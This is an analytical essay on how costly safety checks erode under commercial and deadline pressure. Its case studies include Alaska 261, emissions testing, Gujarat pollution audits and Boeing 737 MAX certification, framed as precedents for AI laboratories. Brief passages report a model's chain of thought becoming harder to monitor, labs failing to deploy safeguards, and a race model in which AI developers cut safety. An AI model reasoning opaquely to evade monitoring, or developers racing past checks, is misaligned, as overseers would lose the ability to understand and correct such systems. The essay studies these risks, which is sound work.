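# How costly verification erodes under commercial and schedule pressure, and what the precedents show about AI laboratories

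## What verification costs and what counts as its erosion

Verification means checking that a product or decision meets its requirements, using evidence that does not rest on the maker's word. Aircraft makers, banks, nuclear operators and drug companies all spend heavily on it. Each of these industries has at least one well-documented case in which the checking grew weaker, or was replaced by something cheaper, amid pressure from competitors, budgets or deadlines. People now reread those cases out of a newer worry that competition between AI companies will remove the rules that keep AI-produced work understandable to humans.

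### The terms

A house buyer who hires her own surveyor is verifying the condition of the house. Reading the seller's brochure doesn't count as verification, even if the brochure is accurate. The buyer has to pay for the survey and wait perhaps a week for it, and both are harder to accept when someone else wants the same house.

Commercial pressure is the influence of costs, sales and rivals on a decision. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to run them. A garage that fails a car may lose the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Pass rates alone cannot prove leniency, but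 cleaner cars are an unlikely explanation because the effect appeared only where neighbouring garages could take customers away, and it was stronger for cars whose results mechanics could most easily fake.

Schedule pressure is the influence of a deadline on a decision, whoever set the deadline and why. It can arise without commercial pressure, as it does for health department inspectors who visit restaurants. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) found that inspectors cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit risked running past the end of their usual working day. Each additional inspection within a day also brought about 3% fewer citations, which Ibanez and Toffel attributed to fatigue. The later journal version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, reports both effects. They are small, and presumably no health department decided to inspect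 less carefully late in the day.

Legibility is the degree to which a competent person can follow how a system works and why it was built that way. A fuse box with a label on every switch is more legible than the same box without labels, though both carry the same current. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the decisions of AI agents (systems that plan and act with some independence), and distinguishes it from auditability. An agent is auditable if an investigator can reconstruct what it did, and legible if people can understand its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. A complete log of actions can make an agent auditable without making it legible, because the log may not show why the agent took them.

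A legibility constraint is a rule that AI-produced code, designs, research or reasoning must stay legible, even if this reduces speed or performance. For example, a small company might let an AI assistant build its payroll spreadsheet but require every step to have its own labelled column, so that the bookkeeper can follow it. One dense formula might do the same job faster. The columns slow the work every month but help only when something goes wrong or needs changing, so a manager in a hurry will always have a reason to drop the rule.

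AI laboratories are in something like that manager's position, with far more money at stake. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, in the Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI and Anthropic racing each other toward stock-market listings while some of their own staff warn of catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that the leading laboratories must outpace competitors to earn it back. Meanwhile, one of the main ways to see what these systems are doing may be getting less reliable. Developers have for years monitored the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before it answers. OpenAI said that this text was harder to monitor in its GPT-6 Astra model than in the predecessor, according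 to Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers quoted by Gioino (2026) in *We can't trust them completely*, say that laboratories have many times failed to deploy internal safeguards. None of this shows that a laboratory gave up a legibility constraint because of pressure from a rival, and the industry's history is too short to settle whether one would. Older industries have decades of accident reports and inspection data on costly checks under pressure, so people look there, at some risk of learning mainly from disasters.

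### The cost rule

Suppose a check costs c. A fault is present with probability p, the check finds a fault that is present with probability d, and an undetected fault does damage L. Without the check the expected damage is p·L. With it, only the missed faults get through, and the expected damage falls to p·(1 − d)·L. The difference is what the check is worth, so society gains from it when

c < p·d·L.

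The firm that pays for the check counts only the damage that it will itself have to bear. If that is a share s of the whole, the firm gains only when

c < s·p·d·L.

The rule leaves out false alarms and the cost of repairing what the check finds. It also assumes that somebody knows p and d, which is often the hardest part. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence similar to the first inequality in 1947, in a case about a sunken barge. Under his test, a precaution is due when its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm times the size of the harm. In 1986 W. Edwards Deming, a writer on quality control, advised factories to inspect every incoming part when the fraction of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). Deming's rule is the first inequality rearranged, for a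 check that catches every defect.

Suppose the check costs $2 million, the probability of a fault is 1%, the check has a 50% chance of finding it, and the fault would cause $1 billion in damage. The check is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $5 million, to society, so it should be done. But a firm that bears 30% of the damage would gain only $1.5 million and skips the check, even if everyone there is careful and honest.

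A firm might bear only 30% of the damage it does for either of two reasons that Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*: victims may never bring it to court, or it may be unable to pay the full award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the consequences of the second. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. In the terms used here, his s is 0.3. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The utility may invest too little in the plant's safety, and it may build a plant that it should not build at all.

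The size of this effect depends on the legal rule. The worked example assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care pays nothing, and Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care. If a court would treat the $2 million check as proper care, a firm that skips it faces an expected payment of 1% of $300 million, or $3 million, and a firm that performs it faces none, so even the 30% firm checks. This works only if the court knows which checks were due and whether the firm carried them out. Insurers have the same difficulty. Shavell notes that they can tie a premium to a safety device they can see, but if they cannot tell how well a utility trains its operators, full cover weakens the utility's reason to train them.

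Delay adds a second wedge. Suppose the check delays the product and the firm loses $4 million in sales to a rival. This raises the private cost of the check to $6 million, so even a firm that bears all the damage under strict liability will skip a check worth $5 million. Most of that $4 million is no loss to society, because the rival gains roughly what the firm loses and customers still get a product. Some of it is a loss, because some buyers would have preferred the delayed product and some may go without in the meantime. If the product is a medicine with no substitute, the delay has a real social cost, which belongs in c. Higher damages can close the first wedge by raising s to 1, but they reduce the second only if they exceed the harm done.

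The table gives the same example for each decider, along with the fault probability at which the check would start to pay.

| Decider | Cost of the check | Benefit at p = 1% | Check pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2 million | $5 million | 0.4% |
| Firm bearing all the damage | $2 million | $5 million | 0.4% |
| Firm bearing 30% | $2 million | $1.5 million | 1.33% |
| Firm bearing all the damage, with delay | $6 million | $5 million | 1.2% |
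| Firm bearing 30%, with delay | $6 million | $1.5 million | 4% |

At a fault rate of 5%, every decider in the table would buy the check, and at 0.1% none would. The firm and everyone else disagree at rates in between, where faults are rare enough that the firm would risk skipping the check but costly enough that everyone else would want it done.

### Erosion and sensible pruning

The rule also implies that some checks should be dropped. If p has really fallen, or a cheaper method finds as much, keeping the old check wastes money. A falling verification budget is therefore poor evidence of erosion. From 2004, New York tested cars of model year 1996 and newer by reading their onboard computers instead of measuring the exhaust. The new test was faster and cost much less, with no obvious loss of power to find faults. Bennett and colleagues explain that it can identify problems before they become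 severe, while the old tailpipe procedure was notoriously easy to manipulate.

Verification erodes when a check becomes less able to find faults without anyone having decided to accept that decline, knowing what was being given up. If someone did make that decision, the check was pruned. Whether the pruning was sensible is a separate question, to be settled by applying the cost rule with all of L counted. The firm in the worked example that does the calculation and skips the check has pruned at other people's expense. That may be worse than erosion, and it calls for a different remedy, since telling the firm what it is giving up will change nothing.

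The second question is harder to answer than it looks, because people usually judge a check by what it finds, which depends on both p and d. In the worked example, the check catches a fault in 0.5% of products. If its power falls from 50% to 10% while the product stays the same, it catches a fault in only 0.1%, and the records look like those of a better product. A manager who multiplies 0.1% by $1 billion gets a benefit of $1 million, less than the check's cost, and proposes to abolish it. That calculation is correct for the check in its present state, but it leaves out the $4 million of value that restoring the old power would bring back.

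A clear case of erosion contributed to the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 into the Pacific on January 31, 2000, which killed all 88 people on board. On the MD-83 airliner, a jackscrew, a long threaded rod turning in a nut, moves the horizontal stabilizer that controls the aircraft's pitch. Nothing else does that job if the threads fail. Mechanics checked for wear by measuring the slack between screw and nut, which is called an end play check. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Safety Recommendation* (2003) traces how often the airline did this. The airline always measured at every second C check, a major periodic maintenance visit, so the interval grew whenever it spaced out its C checks. In 1985 the interval was 5,000 flight hours. By 1988 the airline was counting in months, and 26 months meant about 6,400 hours. In 1996 the interval became 30 months, which came to about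 9,550 hours because the aircraft were also flying more. The manufacturer recommended 7,000 or 7,200 hours.

Inspections became less likely to catch a worn nut before it failed, because more time passed between measurements. Nobody specifically decided to accept this. The airline's director of reliability testified that the individual tasks tied to the C check were not considered separately in 1996. The accident aircraft was last measured in September 1997, when one of the two readings was exactly at the permitted maximum of 0.040 inch. The next measurement was due in March 2000. At the manufacturer's interval, mechanics would have measured again at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash. The NTSB named insufficient lubrication as the cause of the wear, and the longer checking interval as a contributing cause because it let the threads wear through without a chance of detection.

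The 1996 decision as a whole is a more doubtful case of erosion. Spacing out C checks affected many tasks, but the decision was deliberate. The airline gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, an analysis of the maintenance histories of five aircraft, and the FAA approved the change in advance. The analysis identified two tasks as unsuitable for a longer interval, lubricating the wing doors and the elevator hinges, and the airline moved them to separate, shorter schedules. People seem to have considered what they would lose by spacing out the checks. *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (The Seattle Times, 2000) reports a statement from soon after the crash in which Alaska defended its long intervals between jackscrew lubrications in similar terms, as the result of "demonstrated reliability".

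Five aircraft histories can demonstrate only limited reliability. If one aircraft in a hundred has a fault, five chosen at random will all be free of it about 95% of the time. The airline and the regulator therefore knew a fair amount about common faults but almost nothing about rare ones. The NTSB made a related objection, that a lack of past trouble should not, in general, justify checking a critical part less often. The answer to the second question is yes for the wing doors and hinges but no for the jackscrew, even though the same package and the same approval covered all of them.

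## Why competition underfunds checks that buyers cannot see

Someone choosing a flight in 1999 could compare fares and departure times, but not how often airlines measured their jackscrews. An airline that measured more often than its rivals would have paid for the extra work and probably sold no more tickets. Measurement frequency is an example of unobservable quality, which buyers cannot judge before purchase and sometimes cannot judge afterward. Economists have several explanations of why competing firms spend too little on such qualities, and one good explanation of why they often spend enough. But most of the hard evidence comes from markets where the checkers themselves compete, and those markets work differently.

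### What buyers can find out

Buyers can judge some products, such as restaurant meals, only by using them. Economists call these experience goods. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added another category, credence goods, whose quality a buyer may never be able to judge. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the organ was diseased or healthy, so he has to take the surgeon's word that he needed the operation.

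A check on common faults is close to an experience good. If a phone maker stops testing batteries and a tenth of them die within a month, buyers will soon find out. A check on rare faults is closer to a credence good. The check in the previous section's worked example caught a fault in one product in 200, so if the maker had skipped it, 199 buyers in 200 would have noticed nothing. The other buyer would learn only that the product had failed. Since the check misses half of the faults even when the maker runs it, that buyer could not tell whether it had been skipped.

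### How makers come to skip the check

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. In his example, sellers know how good their used cars are, but buyers know only the average quality. Buyers therefore offer an average price, the owners of the best cars refuse it, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

The same thing can happen to checked products. Suppose half the makers in a market check what they sell. A checked product costs $120 to make and is worth $130 to a buyer, while an unchecked one costs $95 and is worth $100. Checking is worthwhile, since a checked product creates $10 of value and an unchecked one only $5. But buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $115, the average of the two values. Makers who check lose $5 on every sale and leave the market. Buyers then realize that only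 unchecked products remain, and pay no more than $100.

If more than two thirds of the makers had checked at the start, buyers would have paid over $120 and the careful makers could have stayed in the market. But makers can stop checking, whereas Akerlof's sellers cannot change the cars they own. A maker who stops saves $25 per product and still gets the market price, because no buyer notices. So even a market that starts with only checked products will lose them unless something else keeps makers checking.

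A monopolist would face the same temptation, since it would save the same $25. Competition matters because it removes the option of resisting. A conscientious monopolist can keep checking and accept a lower profit, but a firm with costs of $120 cannot survive for long at a market price of $100. Removing competition does not restore the check either. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks holding their diesel cars' exhaust-cleaning fluid, which gave buyers more luggage space but exposed everyone else to more nitrogen oxides.

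In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides his effort between several tasks, only some of which his employer can measure. If the tasks compete for his attention, a bigger reward for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. A flat wage can therefore be best, even when the employer could measure part of the work perfectly. This depends on people doing some unmeasured work without extra pay, which seems right for most engineers. An engineer with a bonus for shipping on time will probably still look for rare failures, but not for as long. The model does not depend on competition between firms, but a firm with rivals close behind has more reason to offer such a bonus.

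A buyer may also know exactly what it is getting and still be unable to do anything about it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, examines this problem, mainly in prisons. A private contractor keeps the money it saves and may cut costs in any way the contract does not forbid. A public manager needs the government's approval for changes and keeps only part of the gain. The contractor therefore has a stronger incentive both to cut costs and to find improvements. Whether to contract out depends on how much the cost-cutting harms qualities that the contract could not specify, such as how guards treat prisoners. Verification has many such qualities, including how hard a reviewer thinks about a design before signing the review that the contract requires.

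### Why reputation can be enough

Many firms nevertheless sell good products whose quality buyers cannot see in advance. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) offers an explanation. If a firm profits on each sale and buyers will leave when they discover that it has cheated, it has a reason not to cheat, because it would lose its future profits. Buyers should therefore distrust a price too low to leave the firm a profit, since that firm would have no future profits to lose.

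Carl Shapiro argued in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) that competition does not eliminate this premium, because a new firm must first sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers learn to trust it. The premium it earns later only repays that investment.

A simplified version shows how large the profit must be. Suppose a check costs c a year and a firm that skips it faces a probability q of discovery, after which all its buyers leave for good. Let m be the firm's annual profit, and let δ be the value it places today on a dollar of profit next year. Skipping the check for one year saves c and puts all later profits at risk, which are worth δm/(1 − δ) today. The firm keeps checking if

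c ≤ q·δ·m/(1 − δ).

If a check costs $2 million a year and a firm has δ = 0.9, an annual profit of about $220,000 is enough to keep the firm honest when buyers always find out within a year that it skipped the check. If buyers have only a 1% chance of finding out, the required profit is about $22 million. If they are certain to find out, but only after ten years, it is about $3.7 million, because the firm keeps ten years of savings first. A firm near bankruptcy, or a manager who expects to leave soon, might have a δ of 0.5, which raises the required profit to $200 million when the chance of discovery is 1%.

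Reputation works well for faults that are common and show up quickly, in firms with healthy margins that expect to be around for a long time. It works badly for the rare faults that the most expensive checks are meant to catch. Buyers also cannot take away more than the firm's future profits, however much damage it does. Liability is supposed to cover the rest, but limited assets weaken liability too, as Shavell showed with his example of an underfunded electric utility.

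### Racing to be first

In some industries the main reward goes to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind between teams building the first powerful AI system. Teams in the model skimp on safety because precautions slow them down, even though there are no buyers to deceive.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of success, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.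 When μ is high, skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains a team little.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e times the safety level that the teams have in common. The price is an extra chance ε of disaster in those cases, one in n, where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

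safety level = μ/(e·n),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More rivals make each team more reckless because it is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved two further versions of the model. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take greater risks. In the other, every team knows every team's capability. The runner-up could overtake the leader by taking enough risk, but this isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety level is at or below its lead divided by the enmity, e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3.

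The table applies their formulas to μ = 2 and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The most capable team wins in all three versions. Every team cuts corners on safety, but none overtakes another, so the only lasting effect is a higher chance of disaster. All the teams would gain from an agreement to stay safe, if they could enforce it.

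More enmity raises the risk here. Adding teams can also raise it, but sometimes lowers it. When μ = 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to come first against more teams.

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities is worse than knowing nothing. The teams learn about each other's capability but never about each other's precautions, which is the kind of information that would help them keep an agreement, so the result is not an argument against openness in general. The model also has a single prize and no regulator, and it assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Armstrong and colleagues show that careful teams could race each other into danger, and they identify some conditions that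 would make this worse. Because they present no data, their model can't be used to judge how close any actual industry comes to those conditions.

### Competition among checkers

Buyers would like makers to check their products but cannot see whether they do. A trustworthy outside checker could solve this problem by telling buyers which products are sound. But if makers choose and pay the checker, checkers compete for the business of makers, who want their products to pass. Similarly, a car owner who pays a garage for an emissions test knows whether the car passed and wants it to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust cannot see how good the test was. Competition among checkers may therefore give their customers what they want and make the checks worse.

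The studies below are all about competition among checkers, so they are only indirect evidence about competition among producers, such as two aircraft makers racing each other to market.

The largest case is New York's vehicle emissions tests. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage and compared similar cars across garages. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars fail, that turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect. Over four years, the effect added up to at least 39,000 extra passes.

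Two further comparisons support the idea that garages were trying to win or keep customers. New garages, which had few regulars and often closed within two years, responded several times as strongly to nearby rivals as established garages did. For luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around, rivals made almost no difference. Still, garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues say they cannot definitively call the relationship causal. Fixed prices may also have enlarged the effect, since leniency was one of the few things a garage could offer instead of a lower price.

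The number of rivals explains only a small part of the leniency in vehicle emissions testing, since even a garage with no competitor within two blocks has customers to please. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

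Credit ratings offer a test with much larger firms. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the judgment. Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, gained a substantial share. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's share between industries to measure how much competition the two incumbents faced. Where Fitch was stronger, the incumbents' ratings were higher, matched bond investors' view of risk less closely, and predicted defaults less well. The weaker prediction of defaults matters most, because higher ratings alone could mean that the borrowers had become safer.

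However, Fitch did not gain its share at random, and if it grew fastest in industries that differed in other ways, those differences could explain the pattern. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the result and found it sensitive to how one controls for industry characteristics. The ratings case is therefore suggestive at best. It also concerns corporate borrowers, so the failed ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 need a separate explanation.

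Another approach is to keep the same number of checkers but change who hires and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best evidence of this kind, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

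The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected half of them, assigned their auditors at random, and paid those auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year the researchers tied the auditors' pay to how well their readings agreed with the engineers'. Towards the end, engineers also made surprise visits to plants still under the old system to check how accurate its audits were.

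The audits under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where actual pollution levels rarely fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the reduction. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but random assignment, higher pay and the repeat visits had all been introduced together a year earlier. The experiment shows that auditors become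 more honest when the terms of their employment stop rewarding leniency. It doesn't show whether the amount of competition matters, because it didn't vary the number of auditors competing for work. It also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely in water and at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings reduces that figure to between 0.11 and 0.14. The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense because plants slightly over the limit still had little reason to clean up, even now that their auditors were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% where it exceeded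 ten times the limit.

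## Delegated checking: aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants for their fees but worked for separate firms. In the United States, many of the people who check a new airliner on the government's behalf work for the company that builds it. This arrangement became notorious after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Official investigators agree on most of what happened but disagree about how much the arrangement was to blame.

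### Checking on the regulator's behalf

Delegation means that the maker's staff carry out checks on behalf of the regulator. The regulator decides which checks to hand over, supervises the people who make them, and can take the work back. Under self-certification, the maker's declaration that its product meets the requirements is enough. In an outside audit, the checker belongs to a different organization, even if the maker pays. Delegation is in tension with the idea that verification should not rest on the maker's word, because the evidence comes from employees who are supposed to set aside their employer's interests while they check.

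The FAA has delegated some of its work for about a century, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). It used to supervise individual engineers directly. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which grew out of a 2004 rule change, it authorizes a whole unit inside a company and mainly oversees how the unit works. Boeing's unit is the largest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, puts it at about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers.

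The members of the unit who approve designs are called authorized representatives. Boeing employs them, but they represent the FAA when they check a design, and FAA rules prohibit anyone at the company from putting undue pressure on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that in practice, representatives with a problem had to try to solve it inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's engineers. They could contact the engineers directly only to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented, and afterwards they had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

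An ODA unit can help to certify a design or a finished aircraft. The FAA issues a type certificate for a design after the maker has shown, and the FAA has found, that it complies with the regulations. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one aircraft is safe to operate, and issuing it is the last stage of that aircraft's production. An inspector may find that a mechanic left a bolt out of one aircraft. But a design fault is in every aircraft, and inspecting them individually won't reveal it because each one matches the approved drawings.

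The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. It treated the MAX as an amendment to that design, so the checks covered only what Boeing had changed and whatever the changes affected. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) says the FAA and Boeing divided the work into 93 certification plans. The FAA initially kept 58 of them and delegated 35, then adjusted the division over the next five years.

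### How MCAS changed

Boeing built the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's best-selling jet. An analyst cited in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion, compared with about $3 billion for putting new engines on the existing 737.

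The MAX would also be cheaper for airlines if their 737 pilots could switch to it without simulator training. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The MAX's chief project engineer later told the House committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

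The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. On the Southwest contract alone, avoiding the training therefore made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than one or two percentage points. Other airlines also wanted to avoid it, which would raise that threshold somewhat.

The new engines were larger and Boeing had to mount them in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. In some high-speed turns, it might not have met the FAA's requirements. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that sensor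 gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily.

Boeing assumed a pilot would respond to a mistaken MCAS activation within four seconds. The figure comes from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second for a pilot to recognize a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree in four seconds. But test pilots know a fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic".

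The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what happened next from Boeing's emails and minutes. In June 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorized representative accepted this. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

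On March 30, 2016, after flight tests had shown poor handling near a stall, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer much further at low speed. Boeing did not re-evaluate the system afterwards or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. One of the managers, the chief project engineer, later said he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

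Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. In June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot during a test flight, and a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. His colleagues discounted the concerns, and he did not report them to the FAA.

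The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Its pilots flew with it in certification tests, and the agency kept approval of the flight controls for several years before delegating that work to Boeing. But it lacked a description of the final version of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to cover the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. The description was spread across several documents, none of which made clear which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing also gave the FAA only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and kept the detailed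 assumptions in internal papers.

### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. The survey covered Boeing's representatives in general, so it does not show how much pressure the people reviewing MCAS were under, or whether those who felt pressure gave in to it. Still, respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate to their own employer, and the FAA's oversight office reached a similar conclusion from its own interviews with representatives.

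The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to look after the FAA's interests. One involved the 2013 decision to downplay MCAS, and another involved the 2016 concerns. In a third, at least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

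The last concerned a cockpit alert that should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, because the software made it depend on an optional display. A representative agreed that the repair could wait until 2020. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect. The FAA's acting head said that the regulations did not require such an alert, but that it had to work once it was part of the approved design. An inspector could have caught this fault by comparing the finished aircraft with that design, but MCAS would have passed the same check.

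Boeing's factory was also under pressure, which is a separate issue from pressure on the design. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant in Renton, Washington, told the general manager of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality. When they met, Pierson said that the military would have halted production over such problems. Pierson testified that the manager replied, "the military is not a profit-making organization".

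The known causes of the crashes do not include the careless assembly that Pierson's warnings might suggest. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a used part, not one from the Renton production line. A repair shop in Florida had rebuilt it, and a mechanic in Indonesia fitted it the day before the crash. Even a perfectly assembled MAX would have had an MCAS that relied on one sensor.

### Did delegation cause the crashes?

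The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. Its Democratic majority staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that drew on some 600,000 pages of records. Years before the crashes, Boeing's authorized representatives had asked about the single sensor and repeated activation, the features that turned out to matter most. If they had worked for the FAA, the agency would have heard their questions, and Boeing would have had to answer them to get its certificate.

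The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a more limited view, noting that delegation is common around the world and, with adequate involvement by the regulator, "does not in itself compromise safety". In this case the FAA's involvement was inadequate. The agency at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it without understanding the system well. The reviewers believed greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, so fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. Nobody can test this judgment, but it identifies the step at which the FAA might have caught the fault.

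A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation more strongly. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, called the system effective, and warned against dismantling it. But the committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and relied heavily on briefings and interviews with the people who ran the system. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the secretary that the report fell short (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell to Chao*, 2020). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, replied that his investigation had already found several points where the process failed (Aviation Week, *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*).

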